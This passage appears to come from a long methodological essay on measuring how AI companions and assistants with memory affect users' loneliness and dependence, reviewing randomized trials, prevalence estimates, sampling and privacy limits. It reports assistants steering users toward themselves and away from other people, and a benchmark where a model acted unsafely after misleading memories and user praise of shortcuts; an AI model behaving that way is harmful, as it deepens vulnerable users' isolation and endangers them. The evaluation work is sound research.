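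The nurse's memory store had the same fault, since it kept her habit but not the warning. An evaluator who wants to know why the assistant stopped objecting should also send the probes with her full chats. If the assistant objects when it has the chats but not when it has the store, the cause is probably the way the chats were condensed.

None of these histories is long enough to show how a relationship changes over months. *RealCompanion* (2026) releases every message that ten people sent to an AI companion over a period of months. Evaluators could use such a collection to build snapshots at several dates, although ten people can't represent all users.

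### Adapting the protocol to dependence and isolation

The man in the first example began by asking for breathing exercises and eight weeks later was asking for help with a text to his sister. Suppose an evaluator has snapshots of his memory store from weeks 1 and 8, and so doesn't need to replay the history. The evaluator writes 20 probes, such as "I've had a bad day" or "Should I go out with friends tonight or stay in?", which must make sense at either date and to a model that knows nothing about him. The evaluator then collects five replies to each probe and has a judge mark every reply that steers the man toward the assistant instead of other people. The figures here are invented.

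| Memory given to the model | Week 1 | Week 8 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Another user's, of the same length | 12% | 16% | +4 |
| His own | 14% | 37% | +23 |

The first row should differ between the two dates only by chance, because a model without memory has no information about which week it is. If it changes a lot, the company has probably changed the model. The second row shows the effect of having more text of any kind. Subtracting its rise leaves 19 points that depend on what this man's store contains. Replies to the same probe tend to be alike, so the evaluator should treat the figures as coming from 20 probes, not 100 independent replies. Pulipaka and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole questions when they calculate their intervals.

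The table uses a difference in scores because the third condition for a memory-induced violation often can't be applied to emotional harms. If the assistant tells Ruth to talk to it before ringing Priya, an evaluator can trace the advice to the entry "Prefers to talk things over with me." But if every reply is only a little warmer and more agreeable, no single entry is responsible. *OP-Bench* (2026) found that replies written with memory contained more deferential and agreeing language than replies written without it, whatever the user's background. Its prompt for replies with memory also asked the model to be personalized and engaging, so some of the difference may have come from that instruction. An evaluator should therefore keep the instructions identical in every test condition and change only the memory.

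Dropping the third condition makes chance a bigger problem. Suppose a model fails a probe by steering the user toward itself in 20% of replies, with or without memory. In 16% of pairs, only the reply with memory will fail, and in another 16%, only the reply without memory will fail. Counting only the first group would make memory appear to cause failures in 16% of pairs, but subtracting the second group from the first gives the correct effect of zero.

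Memory can also make a reply better than the no-memory baseline. A model with no record of Priya can't suggest ringing her, and one with a record of an abusive relative may be right to advise against a visit. The evaluator should therefore also score useful suggestions of human contact, and a second judge with access to the record should decide whether any steering away from people was justified. The first judge should see only the message and the reply, with names replaced, because mentioning the man's sister would reveal that the model had his memory.

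### What frozen probes leave out

Freezing the memory makes the comparison fair, but it also breaks the loop in which the assistant's replies, the user's messages and the memory store may reinforce one another. Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) kept part of this loop running for three rounds in *MemEvoBench*. They started with deliberately misleading memories, added each reply to the store, and in some runs also added comments from a simulated user who praised risky shortcuts and complained about caution. On tasks using software tools, DeepSeek-V3.2 acted unsafely in 84% of third-round cases without this feedback and in 94% with it. Both runs used the same questions, so harder questions don't explain the gap, but it is only about eight of 83 cases. Because the starting memories were misleading, this is also a test of contaminated memory rather than ordinary use.

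An evaluator could run similar loops with a simulated user who becomes more or less dependent, but the result would rest on assumptions about how people respond. Frozen probes avoid those assumptions by measuring only the assistant's behavior. But they can't show how the user would have changed without memory, because the history behind the snapshots already includes his reactions to an assistant that remembered him. The man may have returned every night because the assistant asked how things were going with his sister. In that case, memory deepened his dependence even if his probes get equally good replies with and without it. To measure that effect, researchers would have to randomly assign people to an assistant with or without memory and then follow them.

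## Checking the scores against what happens to people

A judge can read every conversation between a person and an assistant and still not know whether the assistant harmed the person. Suppose 200 of a service's 1,000 users chat heavily. In week 8, half of the heavy users are lonely, compared with a fifth of the others. Two different histories could lead to these figures.

| | Heavy users lonely on day 1 | Others lonely on day 1 | Heavy users lonely in week 8 | Others lonely in week 8 |
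|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely people use the assistant more | 50% | 20% | 50% | 20% |
| Heavy use makes people lonelier | 20% | 20% | 50% | 20% |

The chats from week 8 could look the same in both cases, and earlier chats would help only if people who were already lonely had said so from the start. Researchers could tell the two cases apart with a questionnaire on day 1, but they still couldn't rule out that some people lost a partner in week 3, became lonely and then began to chat more. To rule out such explanations, researchers have to randomly assign people to different assistants, or to an assistant or none, so that the groups differ at the start only by chance.

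### A month with a warmer or colder assistant

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports two such trials with 3,534 adults in the United Kingdom. The team, from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, used a steering vector to vary how hard Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, tried to befriend its user. A steering vector is a set of numbers, which they added to the model's internal activity as it wrote. They used five settings from −1 to +1, with 0 leaving the model unchanged. At high settings the model joked, claimed feelings and life experiences, and showed an interest in the user. At low settings it was cold and formal. In a preliminary study, 297 people confirmed that higher settings came across as more relationship-seeking and that the replies stayed coherent.

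In the longer trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk with the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had one session, and 1,303 of them answered a follow-up survey about a month later. Within each trial, people were randomly assigned a setting, a topic (personal matters or government policy), and a model with or without memory of earlier chats. They were not randomly assigned to one trial or the other, so comparisons between the trials are weaker evidence than comparisons within either.

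The table compares the two relationship-seeking settings with the two relationship-avoiding ones in the month-long trial. A standard deviation (SD) is roughly the typical distance between one person's score and the average.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was, first session (0–100) | +11 |
| How engaging the model was, twentieth session (0–100) | +4 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over (0–100) | +6.0 |
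| Feeling understood by the model (0–100) | +10.3 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future (0–100) | +5.8 |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 SD (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 SD (−0.02 to 0.10) |

The friendlier models lost some of their appeal with each session while the colder ones gained some, so the friendlier models' lead in engagement shrank. But sadness at parting, which the paper calls separation distress, rose by about 1.9 points a week across all settings, and slightly faster with relationship-seeking models. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a split between liking and wanting, known from addiction research, in which people keep wanting something they enjoy less.

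The rise in sadness came mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose the model for good, so they may have been reacting to the end of the study rather than to an attachment that had grown all month. A second, eight-week trial could test this, because a growing attachment would already show in week 4 and a reaction to the ending would not. The same doubt applies to the finding that 23% of participants came to like the model less while growing sadder at parting. The researchers sorted people by the direction of each trend, whatever its size, so a jump in the last week could move someone into this group. They estimate that a relationship-seeking model adds one such person for every 23 who use it instead of a relationship-avoiding one. This estimate is a good reason to follow these people for longer, but it doesn't measure how often people become dependent.

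The researchers also checked the sadness question against behavior. At the end, participants could leave at once or spend extra, unpaid time saying goodbye to the model. About 44% said goodbye, and they had reported more sadness than those who left at once (65.6 against 35.9). The question therefore seems to capture something about the person. It was less useful for distinguishing between models, since relationship-seeking models as a group did not receive significantly more goodbyes than relationship-avoiding ones.

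This attachment did not come with better health. The interval for emotional health suggests that any average benefit or harm was no more than about 0.05 SD. People who discussed personal matters finished with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy (by 0.06 SD). A comparison with the single-session trial suggests that talking about policy helped, not that talking about personal matters hurt. That comparison was not randomized, and the paper probably misprints its result. It gives the benefit as 0.09 SD with an interval from 0.08 to 0.25, but an estimate would normally be near the middle of its interval.

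### What memory did to people

The month-long trial also compared models with and without memory, which fixed probes do not do. The researchers randomly assigned 999 of the treated participants to a model with memory and 997 to a model without it. To provide the memory, another model summarized each person's conversations by day and by week, and the researchers gave the steered model these summaries with instructions to use them.

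When asked whether the AI seemed to remember earlier conversations, participants whose AI had memory gave an average rating of 83.6 out of 100, compared with 33.0 for those whose AI did not. Memory had no detectable effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful participants found the model, or on their emotional or social health. On attachment, Kirk and colleagues report that memory improved some markers of the relationship but mostly made no difference. Participants on average saw the AI as more of a tool than a friend, but those with memory rated it 3.0 points nearer the friend end of a 100-point scale than those without. They also rated AI assistants in general as seeming 4.5 points more conscious. Memory and topic split the sample equally, and the trial could detect a difference of 0.06 SD between topics, so it would probably have detected an average effect of memory on emotional health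 larger than about 0.1 SD.

That is useful evidence against a large, quick effect on ordinary people, but much weaker evidence about the relationships that worry clinicians. Twenty sessions of 5 to 10 minutes come to about three hours at most, on subjects that people picked from a menu, so little could accumulate in the summaries. Llama-3.1-70B is also far smaller than the leading commercial models and was already dated when the trial ran. Serious harm to a few people may also barely change an average. If memory lowered the emotional health of one user in fifty by one standard deviation, the average would fall by 0.02 SD, too little for this trial to detect.

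The study's most important limitation is that it set participants a schedule of one short conversation each weekday. Memory could do harm by bringing people back more often, as it may have done with the man whose assistant kept asking about his sister. A trial that fixes the number of sessions can't measure that effect. A better trial would randomly assign participants to an assistant with or without memory, let them use it as much as they like, and measure their hours of use as one of the outcomes.

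Asking people whether the assistant remembers them shouldn't replace the randomized comparison. Even among people whose model had no memory, those with relationship-seeking models rated it 13 points higher for remembering them.

### Heavier use and worse outcomes

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the most often cited trial on heavy use. It comes from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, whose product it tested. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. Participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT.

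| Outcome | Scale | Average near the start | Coefficient for daily time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1–4 | 2.22 | +0.03 |
| Contact with other people | 0–5 | 3.23 | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence on the chatbot | 1–5 | 1.45 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use | 1–5 | 1.20 | +0.04 |

A positive coefficient means that, among people with the same first score, those who spent more time with ChatGPT each day tended to finish with higher scores. All four coefficients indicate worse outcomes for heavier users, and each is very unlikely to be due to chance.

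But the researchers didn't assign how long people used ChatGPT. They assigned each person to type or talk, and each person chose how long to continue past the five minutes. Someone whose marriage failed in week 2 might use ChatGPT for longer and also end the month lonelier, even if ChatGPT didn't add to the loneliness. Most participants used it very little, 5.3 minutes a day on average, while the heaviest user averaged almost 28, so a small number of unusual people may account for much of the pattern.

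The comparison between voice and text has a less obvious flaw. People who used a voice were less dependent at the end than people who typed (by 0.07 for the neutral voice and 0.11 for the engaging one), but only after the researchers adjusted for time spent. Voice led people to spend more time, 5.6 and 6.2 minutes a day for the two voices against 4.4 for text. Holding time equal therefore compares people keen enough to type for six minutes with people for whom six minutes of talking was normal, so random assignment no longer makes the groups comparable. An evaluator who wants to measure a feature's effect should compare everyone who got it with everyone who didn't, and treat time as an outcome.

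Loneliness and contact with people both fell slightly over the month across the whole sample. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain this, because every participant used a chatbot and there was no group without one to compare against. The averages for dependence and problematic use in the table serve as the starting point but come from the end of the first week, so they include any dependence that formed in those seven days.

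A linked paper by Phang and colleagues, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, supplied the method for estimating time and the classifiers that labeled the chats. It reports labels by conversation, while Fang and colleagues report them by message, so the two papers' percentages aren't directly comparable. An analysis of platform data can cover far more users than a trial, but like the table above, it can't show whether more time with the chatbot caused the outcomes, because users chose their own hours.

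### Taking the assistant away

Researchers can randomize AI use by paying people to stop. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 American ChatGPT users. They assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 for one day, and used a browser extension to block 36 services.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the group with the long break, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 46th percentile. These participants also met more people in person and reported more social support. Their emotional state and broader well-being did not change detectably. Two weeks after everyone could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 SD.

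About 84% of these people had used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only 3% of their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some said that during the break they asked relatives for recipes or thought through ideas with colleagues instead. A judge looking for emotional dependence in their logs would have found requests for recipes and scored them as showing none. If the effect is real, an assistant can reduce people's contact with others through entirely practical help.

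The effect needs confirming. The team had planned for a difference of 0.3 SD, three times what they found. Small effects that barely reach significance often shrink in repeat studies. Participants knew which group they were in, and some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. The sample also left out anyone who wouldn't give up AI for $40 a week, and those may be the people who depend on it most.

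If extra minutes each day make people lonelier, the heaviest users should benefit most from stopping. Zhao and colleagues found no sign of that. People who had held an account for longer benefited more, however much time they spent each day. This hints that part of the link between heavy use and loneliness in the MIT and OpenAI result exists because loneliness leads to heavier use, though the minutes were self-reported.

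Longer studies exist, but they did not use random assignment. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed users of Character.AI twice, about a year apart. How intensively people used it at the start did not directly predict their well-being a year later. People who were still heavily engaged at the second survey had lower well-being and spent less time with others, but because that survey measured all three at the same time, it can't show which came first.

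### Which questions to ask, and when

An evaluator can borrow most of the questionnaires from these studies.

| What the evaluator wants to know | Questions | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Does the person feel lonely? | Eight-question UCLA Loneliness Scale | Start, then monthly |
| Does the person see other people? | Six-question Lubben scale of social ties, plus the number of people met that day | Monthly, with the daily count on a few days each week |
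| Does the person depend on the assistant? | Agreement with "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week" and similar items | Weekly |
| Is the person depressed or anxious? | PHQ-4, or PHQ-8 for depression alone | Start, then monthly |
| Has a risky habit become ordinary? | A count of the behavior itself | Weekly |

Loneliness and contact need separate questions because a person can feel alone in company or content with few friends. None of the standard scales covers normalization, so for the nurse in the earlier example, the evaluator would ask how many times she drove home after a night shift this week and how many of those times she had slept first.

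Asking questions too often can make the answers less useful. The PHQ questionnaires ask about the past two weeks, so answers given a week apart partly cover the same days. Deng and colleagues' results have this overlap because they used the PHQ-8 before their two-week study, after seven days and after fourteen. Frequent questions can also change what they measure. Someone asked every Friday whether parting from the assistant made her sad may begin to think of it as a parting. To check for this, the evaluator can question a random half of the participants only at the start and the end, then compare their final answers with everyone else's.

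Mood during or just after a chat is a poor substitute for measuring any of these outcomes. Deng and colleagues asked participants about their mood after every five minutes of chat, up to three times a day. The more vulnerable participants showed short-term relief while using companions, which masked a later decline in some of them. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, relationship-seeking models improved mood after a conversation by 2.5 points more than relationship-avoiding ones did, but a month of these conversations had no measurable benefit for emotional health. A developer who relies on ratings at the end of each chat would see only the short-term improvement in mood.

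Participants should complete the full questionnaire before their first session. People who already use the assistant cannot do this, so the evaluator can only measure how they change from the start of the study. The comparison group also needs an activity. De Freitas describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming. Without the word-game group, any habit among the companion users would have looked like an effect specific to the companion.

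### People who stop answering

Dropout can create a difference between groups or hide one. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, 86% of those assigned the long break answered the final survey, compared with 74% of the controls. Money may explain the gap, because participants were paid $80 for completing the long break and $5.71 for completing the single day. The researchers used a method that relies on each person's earlier answers and assumes that those who left would have answered like similar people who stayed. A second analysis gave extra weight to participants who resembled the dropouts and produced similar estimates. Neither method can correct the estimates if people left because of something that happened after their last answer.

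By a rough calculation, if the controls had stayed at the same rate as the other group, about 14% of the control answers would have come from people who in fact left. Those people would need to have been about 0.7 SD less lonely than the controls who stayed to cancel the whole effect on loneliness, which is a large difference. But a difference of less than 0.1 SD would be enough to make the result no longer statistically significant at the usual threshold. Evaluators should publish this kind of calculation beside the main result so that readers can see how wrong the assumption about dropouts would have to be to change the result.

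Losses are much larger over a year. Only 439 of the 1,182 people (37%) in the survey by Zhang and colleagues answered the second time. The researchers corrected for who came back, but the correction rests on assumptions about the 743 who didn't. Of those who returned, 108 had given up Character.AI. People who used it intensively at the first survey were more likely to still use it at the second, so a study that questioned only current users would have kept the most intensive users and missed many of the people who left.

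The evaluator should therefore keep surveying people after they stop using the assistant, and should pay them for answering surveys, not for chatting. Paying this way can help a study keep its participants. Kirk and colleagues paid a fixed wage and allowed one missed session a week, and 91% of the people who began the month-long trial reached the final session, with no difference between the groups. An evaluator with access to logs can also check the text scores of people who stop answering questionnaires but go on chatting. If their scores are worse than those of people who still answer, the surveys are probably missing the users in most trouble.

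### Does an early score predict a later outcome?

These studies set out to learn what assistants do to people. Testing a text score takes a different design, in which a judge scores the early part of each relationship and the evaluator then waits. Suppose the judge scores weeks 1 to 4 without seeing any survey answers, and everyone fills in the loneliness scale at weeks 4 and 12. The evaluator fits this equation:

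loneliness at week 12 = *a* + *b* × loneliness at week 4 + *c* × minutes of use per day + *d* × text score

If *d* is clearly above zero, the text adds information that a short questionnaire and a clock do not. The loneliness score has to come from week 4, not day 1. Otherwise the text score could succeed just by detecting people who had already become lonely during the month, which is useful where no survey exists but isn't a prediction. The evaluator should write down the score, the outcome and the dates in advance, then repeat the test on people whose data weren't used to fit the equation.

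The text score may explain little beyond what people's starting loneliness already predicts. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, loneliness at the start predicted loneliness at the end with a coefficient of 0.88, so most people finished close to where they began. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1 between the text score and the differences in final loneliness that starting loneliness doesn't predict, the study needs about 780 people at week 12, so it would need to recruit about 980 if a fifth drop out. For a correlation of 0.2, it needs about 190 at week 12.

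A count of people is easier to judge than a coefficient. In this invented example, 100 of 1,000 people become much lonelier by week 12, and each method may flag 150 people at week 4.

| Method | Flagged people who became much lonelier | Flagged people who did not | Cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text score | 45 | 105 | 55 |
| Highest loneliness at week 4 | 40 | 110 | 60 |

Of the people the text score flags, 30% get worse, compared with 6% of the rest. Eight survey questions correctly flag only five fewer people, and that difference could easily be luck. Whether the text score is worth adding therefore depends on whether it finds people the survey misses. If the two methods share only 15 of their correct flags, using both would find 70 of the 100 people who get worse.

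Whether a score passes can depend on the outcome it is checked against. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, scoring the replies for relationship-seeking behavior would have predicted sadness at parting fairly well but been useless for predicting emotional health. The shape of the relationship between score and outcome also matters. Attachment peaked at the moderate setting of +0.5 and was lower at +1, where people found the model excessive. Because the replies were still warmer at +1, a straight-line equation would have overestimated attachment to that model.

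A score that predicts well may still be useless as a training target. Lonely people might write in a way that the judge penalizes, and training the assistant to discourage such writing would improve the score without making anyone less lonely. To show that improving the score helps people, a developer has to randomly assign users to two versions of the assistant with different scores and compare the users' questionnaire answers.

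### When the two disagree

A disagreement between two measures doesn't show which one is wrong. At the follow-up in the trial by Zhao and colleagues, people who had taken the long break reported using AI less than the controls did. But among the 326 participants who shared their ChatGPT usage data, the two groups' use did not differ significantly. The surveys asked about AI in general and the data covered only ChatGPT, so they could both be right, but people are also poor at estimating their own use. The evaluator should prefer the log for hours and messages, but the person's own answer is usually better evidence of feelings. Deng and colleagues relied on questionnaires to measure emotion because it shows only faintly in text.

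Sometimes the chats score badly but the person reports being fine. The judge may have misread a joke or a story, the harm may not have appeared yet, or the person may not want to admit on a form that they need a chatbot. Another survey some weeks later can separate a slow harm from a false alarm. Meanwhile, the evaluator can ask a second reader who hasn't seen the first score to review the chats.

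The opposite case, in which the text looks harmless but the person gets worse, is more serious for the metric. One such person proves little, because people become lonely for many reasons unrelated to software. But if users of one version of the assistant get worse more often than a randomized comparison group, the score is missing something. The MIT and OpenAI trial suggests how that can happen. According to the classifiers, the text version had the highest share of empathetic replies (47% of its messages) and of reminders about the value of human company (23%). Yet for the same amount of time spent, its users were more dependent than users of the voice versions. Among heavy users, impersonal conversations were associated with more dependence than freely chosen ones. Both comparisons involve time and so have the weakness already described, but they are a reason to avoid a judge who rewards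 kindness and looks for trouble only in emotional chats.

If either measure gives serious cause for concern about a person, someone should ask how they are, even if the evaluator hasn't settled the disagreement between the measures. Calling the score a measure of harm requires more evidence. If the score fails to predict the chosen outcome in a second group of people, and the study was large enough to detect a useful link, the score's owner should stop describing it as a measure of harm and name it after what the judge sees. A result such as "The assistant discouraged contact with friends in 12% of sessions" would still be worth publishing, and a developer has reason to fix that behavior without waiting for proof that it made anyone lonelier.

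## Computing the metric for a whole service, and what stands in the way

OpenAI and Anthropic have both counted signs of dependence across a whole service, but per week or per conversation rather than per relationship. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, around 0.15% of ChatGPT users and 0.03% of messages show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The signs include exclusive attachment at the expense of the person's relationships, well-being or obligations. OpenAI calls this an initial analysis and warns that because such cases are so rare, small differences in method can change the numbers a lot. It also accepts some false alarms to avoid missing too many real cases.

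The same post contains more data on the assistant than on its users. OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 cut the share of undesired replies in such conversations by about 80%. In a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, the new version behaved as intended 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the old one. A person could get good replies all year and still grow more attached, so neither result shows whether attachment became less common. OpenAI also said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. Those tests use conversations chosen because models tend to fail on them, so they can't show how common dependence is either.

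OpenAI Signals, a set of usage statistics launched in February 2026, would be a natural place for regular updates. OpenAI (2026) says Signals covers how much people use ChatGPT, where they live, how old they are, and whether they use it for work, study or everyday life. The description lists no measure of emotional reliance. OpenAI has also developed "safety summaries" to help ChatGPT recognize risks that only become clear over time, but for now it limits this work to self-harm and harm to others.

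Anthropic's closest equivalent counts conversations. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, had language models rate 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 for several traits, including attachment and reliance. They describe 4,150 conversations in which users showed moderate or severe attachment, for example by telling Claude that it understands them better than anyone, and 3,850 with moderate or severe reliance. If those are all the conversations flagged, each group makes up a little under 0.3% of the sample. These shares aren't comparable with OpenAI's 0.15%, because the units, definitions and users differ.

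Some of these conversations clearly belong to longer relationships. In one cluster, users kept "memory files" so that an AI partner would have the same name, anniversary and shared history every time. But privacy restrictions limited the researchers to single transcripts, so they couldn't link conversations by the same person or tell whether the 4,150 conversations came from 400 people or 4,000.

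### From a weekly share to a yearly one

OpenAI's weekly figure could correspond to very different yearly figures. Suppose the same people use a service every week for a year, and 0.15% of them show signs of attachment in any given week.

| Who shows signs each week | Calculation | Share of users affected during the year | Weeks with signs per affected user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same people | None needed | 0.15% | 52 |
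| A fresh random draw | 1 − (1 − 0.0015)<sup>52</sup> | 7.5% | About 1 |
| Always new people | 52 × 0.15% | 7.8% | 1 |

Sharma and colleagues cite a figure of more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users. For a fixed population of that size, the range is 1.2 million to 62 million people. The low end describes a small group who have been attached all year and may need help, while the high end describes many people who each had one intense week, perhaps after a bereavement, and then moved on.

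The true situation is probably between these two cases. If 150 of 100,000 users show signs each week, and 100 are always the same people while 50 are always new, then 2,700 people (2.7%) show signs during the year. Only the 100 have the lasting pattern that a relationship-level metric should find, and we can't tell from the weekly figure whether there are 100 of them, 150 or none.

The weekly share is also a misleading measure of progress. When numbers are stable, it equals the share of users who become attached each week multiplied by the average number of weeks an attachment lasts. An update that shortened the average attachment from ten weeks to five would halve the weekly share without preventing any new attachments. A rival app that drew attached users away after five weeks would have the same effect.

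How often affected users' messages show signs of attachment can't be calculated from the share of messages alone, because it also depends on how many messages those users send. The rate is one in five if they send as many messages as everyone else, but about one in fifty if they send ten times as many. In either case, the share of messages doesn't show how many weeks this goes on.

To tell the cases apart, the company has to link each person's weeks. A row of 52 yes-or-no marks for each account would be enough to calculate the yearly share and to separate people with one bad week from people with forty, so nobody would have to reread the chats.

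### Sampling relationships

A judge can't read every relationship on a large service, so the evaluator needs a sample. The obvious method, picking messages at random and scoring the relationships they come from, gives the wrong answer because it overrepresents heavy users. Suppose a service has 9,000 light users who have sent 20 messages each and 1,000 heavy users who have sent 2,000 each. Signs of dependence appear in 2% of the light users' relationships and 20% of the heavy users', or 3.8% of all relationships. About 92% of the messages picked will come from heavy users, so the estimate will be about 18.5%.

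Evaluators can fix this by drawing accounts at random and then reading each one's whole record. But the sample still favors frequent users if it includes only accounts active in a particular week, the group OpenAI uses as its denominator. A person who uses the service every week is 52 times as likely to be in that group as someone who uses it for one week a year.

Measuring something this rare takes a lot of work. If 0.15% of relationships show signs, a random sample of 10,000 will contain about 15 cases, and the 95% interval will run from roughly 0.08% to 0.25%. Sharma and colleagues saved effort by having a small model discard irrelevant conversations before a larger one rated the rest. In their checks, the small model kept almost 90% of the conversations with moderate or severe signs.

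That works when a single conversation contains something to notice. It would work less well for the man who asks for help with a text to his sister, because none of his sessions looks worrying on its own. So the evaluator should also read some of the relationships that the screening passed over. Suppose the screening flags 5,000 of a million relationships, and a judge confirms 1,000 of those as cases. If the evaluator reads 2,000 of the other 995,000 in full and finds two more cases, the screening has probably missed about 1,000. But because that estimate rests on only two cases, the real number could be anywhere from about 120 to 3,600.

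Heavy users can dominate the results even when the sample is fair. If 10 of 1,000 users have 30 worrying evenings a month and the others have none, the average is 0.3, a number that is true of no user. If five of the ten then cancel, the average falls by about half, although nothing has changed for the users who stayed. A company should publish how many users had no such evenings, a few, or a month full of them. It should also calculate margins of error from the number of users rather than the number of messages, since 10,000 flagged messages may come from only 12 people.

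### Time at risk and people who leave

An evaluator can't compare two services by the share of their users who develop signs of dependence without watching both groups of users for the same length of time.

| | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Users followed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Average time before signs appear or observation ends | 2 months | 10 months |
| Users who develop signs | 20 (2%) | 50 (5%) |
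| New cases per 1,000 user-months | 10 | 5 |

Users of Service A develop signs at twice the rate, but they don't stay long enough for many of them to show any, so the service looks safer by the simple share. The evaluator also has to choose a unit of time. Weeks with at least one session are usually fairer than calendar months for judging what happens during use, because counting calendar months gives someone who opens the app twice a year the same weight as someone who chats every night.

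People who leave create a harder problem. Suppose 100 people open accounts. In the first month 10 show signs of dependence, and 40 others leave at the end of the month. In the second month, 10 of the remaining 50 show signs. Dividing 20 cases by 100 people gives 20%, but this assumes that none of the 40 who left would have shown signs in the second month. The usual correction assumes that they would have shown signs at the same rate as the 50 who stayed. It multiplies the chances of getting through each month without signs, 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and so gives 28%. If all 40 would have shown signs, the right answer is 60%. Only contacting some of those who left can narrow the range of 20% to 60%.

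The start of a relationship can be missing too, because a study of current users may begin observing the longest-standing ones after the change has happened. Researchers can avoid this by following only accounts opened after the study begins, but they then have to wait a year for a year of data. The start is also lost if a company erases chats after 30 days, because no judge can then compare the sixth month with the first.

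### Updates and rival services

Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude chats only for a limited time, which affected its own attempt to measure a trend. Sharma and colleagues instead used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which Anthropic keeps for longer. They measured how often a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, and how often conditions such as attachment and vulnerability appeared. Both became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025.

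The rise unfolded over months, at about the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the researchers don't attribute it to those models. Users may have grown more comfortable confiding in Claude. Better models may also have given people fewer plain errors to complain about, which would make personal conversations a larger share of those rated. The trend also appeared within the riskiest subjects, such as relationships, so a shift in what people discussed can't explain all of it. These explanations can't be separated after the fact because everyone's circumstances changed at the same time.

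A company can separate them in advance by giving a new model to a random half of accounts and making the other half wait several weeks. Differences between the halves can then come only from the model or from chance. This delays any safety improvement for half the users, and the comparison covers only the wait, which may be too short for dependence to form. The company must also score both halves with the same version of the judge. OpenAI warns that its later measurements may not be comparable with earlier ones because its tools keep changing. Rescoring old chats with the new tools would solve that, if the company still had the chats.

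Random assignment doesn't help with users who switch to a rival, because a provider can't see what they do there. To estimate the metric for people rather than for accounts on one service, researchers have to start with a sample of people who agree to share data from every assistant they use.

### The conflict with privacy

Computing the metric requires recognizing the same person over months and reading what that person wrote in confidence. Privacy rules exist largely to restrict both. China's rules for emotionally interactive AI, which took effect in July 2026, are an example. According to a Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa, users can delete their chat histories, and providers can't pass chats to third parties without clear consent or a legal basis. Providers also need separate consent to train models on sensitive chats unless the law says otherwise. An outside evaluator would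 therefore usually need users' permission to see the chats, and a company would probably need it to train its own judge on them.

There are good reasons for such limits. A year of late-night chats can reveal an affair, an illness or a plan to leave a job. The score is also sensitive, even after the chats are deleted. Emotionally dependent users are the customers least likely to cancel, and a company short of money might use a list of them to raise revenue rather than to improve safety.

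The limits also change the results, because deleted chats leave the same kind of gap as chats that a user keeps out of memory. An evaluator can report how many of the sampled accounts had deletions, but can't know what the deleted chats contained.

### Partial answers

A company can score each session, delete the text on its normal schedule and keep only the scores. The cumulative sum described earlier suits this well, because updating it takes only the newest score, the baseline and the previous sum. The company could follow gradual change for years while storing a few numbers per account under a code instead of a name. However, it could not check old scores against the deleted text. If the judge turns out to mistake role-play for attachment, the company can't rescore the first six months, and a user who disputes a score has no text to point to.

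Scoring on the user's own phone goes further, because the chats never have to reach an evaluator. The phone runs a small judge and sends back only a yes or no. Even that answer is private, so the phone can add noise: half the time, chosen at random, it sends the truth, and otherwise it sends yes or no by the toss of a coin. No single answer then reveals much about its owner, yet the company can estimate the share of true yeses from the total:

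share of true yeses = (share of yeses received − 0.25) ÷ 0.5

The noise makes a rate as low as 0.15% hard to measure. With a million phones, the estimate has a margin of error of about 0.17 percentage points, which is too large to reliably distinguish 0.15% from zero. With 100 million phones, the margin shrinks to about 0.017 points. A judge small enough to run on a phone is also likely to be less accurate than a large one, and people who switch between a phone and a laptop split their record in two.

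Adding noise to the published totals reduces accuracy much less than adding it to each answer. OpenAI does this in Signals through differential privacy, which adds a measured amount of random noise to statistics so that nobody can work back from them to an individual. With a fairly strict setting, the noise would typically change a count of 1,500 people by one or two. However, this protects people only from readers of the statistics, since the company still holds the original data. Signals also leaves out everyone who has opted out of having their data used for training and users with a declared age under 18, so a dependence figure built the same way would miss the teenagers people worry about most.

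Aggregate figures can describe patterns that span several weeks. A company could publish "the share of accounts with signs of attachment in at least eight of the past twelve weeks" with the same protections as any other total, but it would first have to link each account's weeks internally. OpenAI says the goal of Signals is not to track individual usage. That is a reasonable promise for labor statistics, but it rules out the linking this figure requires.

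Donated chats have the opposite strengths. A volunteer can hand over complete histories from several services, answer questionnaires and explain what a message meant. But researchers can't tell from volunteers' chats how common anything is. If dependent users are four times as likely as others to take part, a true share of 0.15% will look like 0.6%, and researchers have no good way to find out the real ratio. The chats also contain the secrets of friends and relatives who never agreed to share them.

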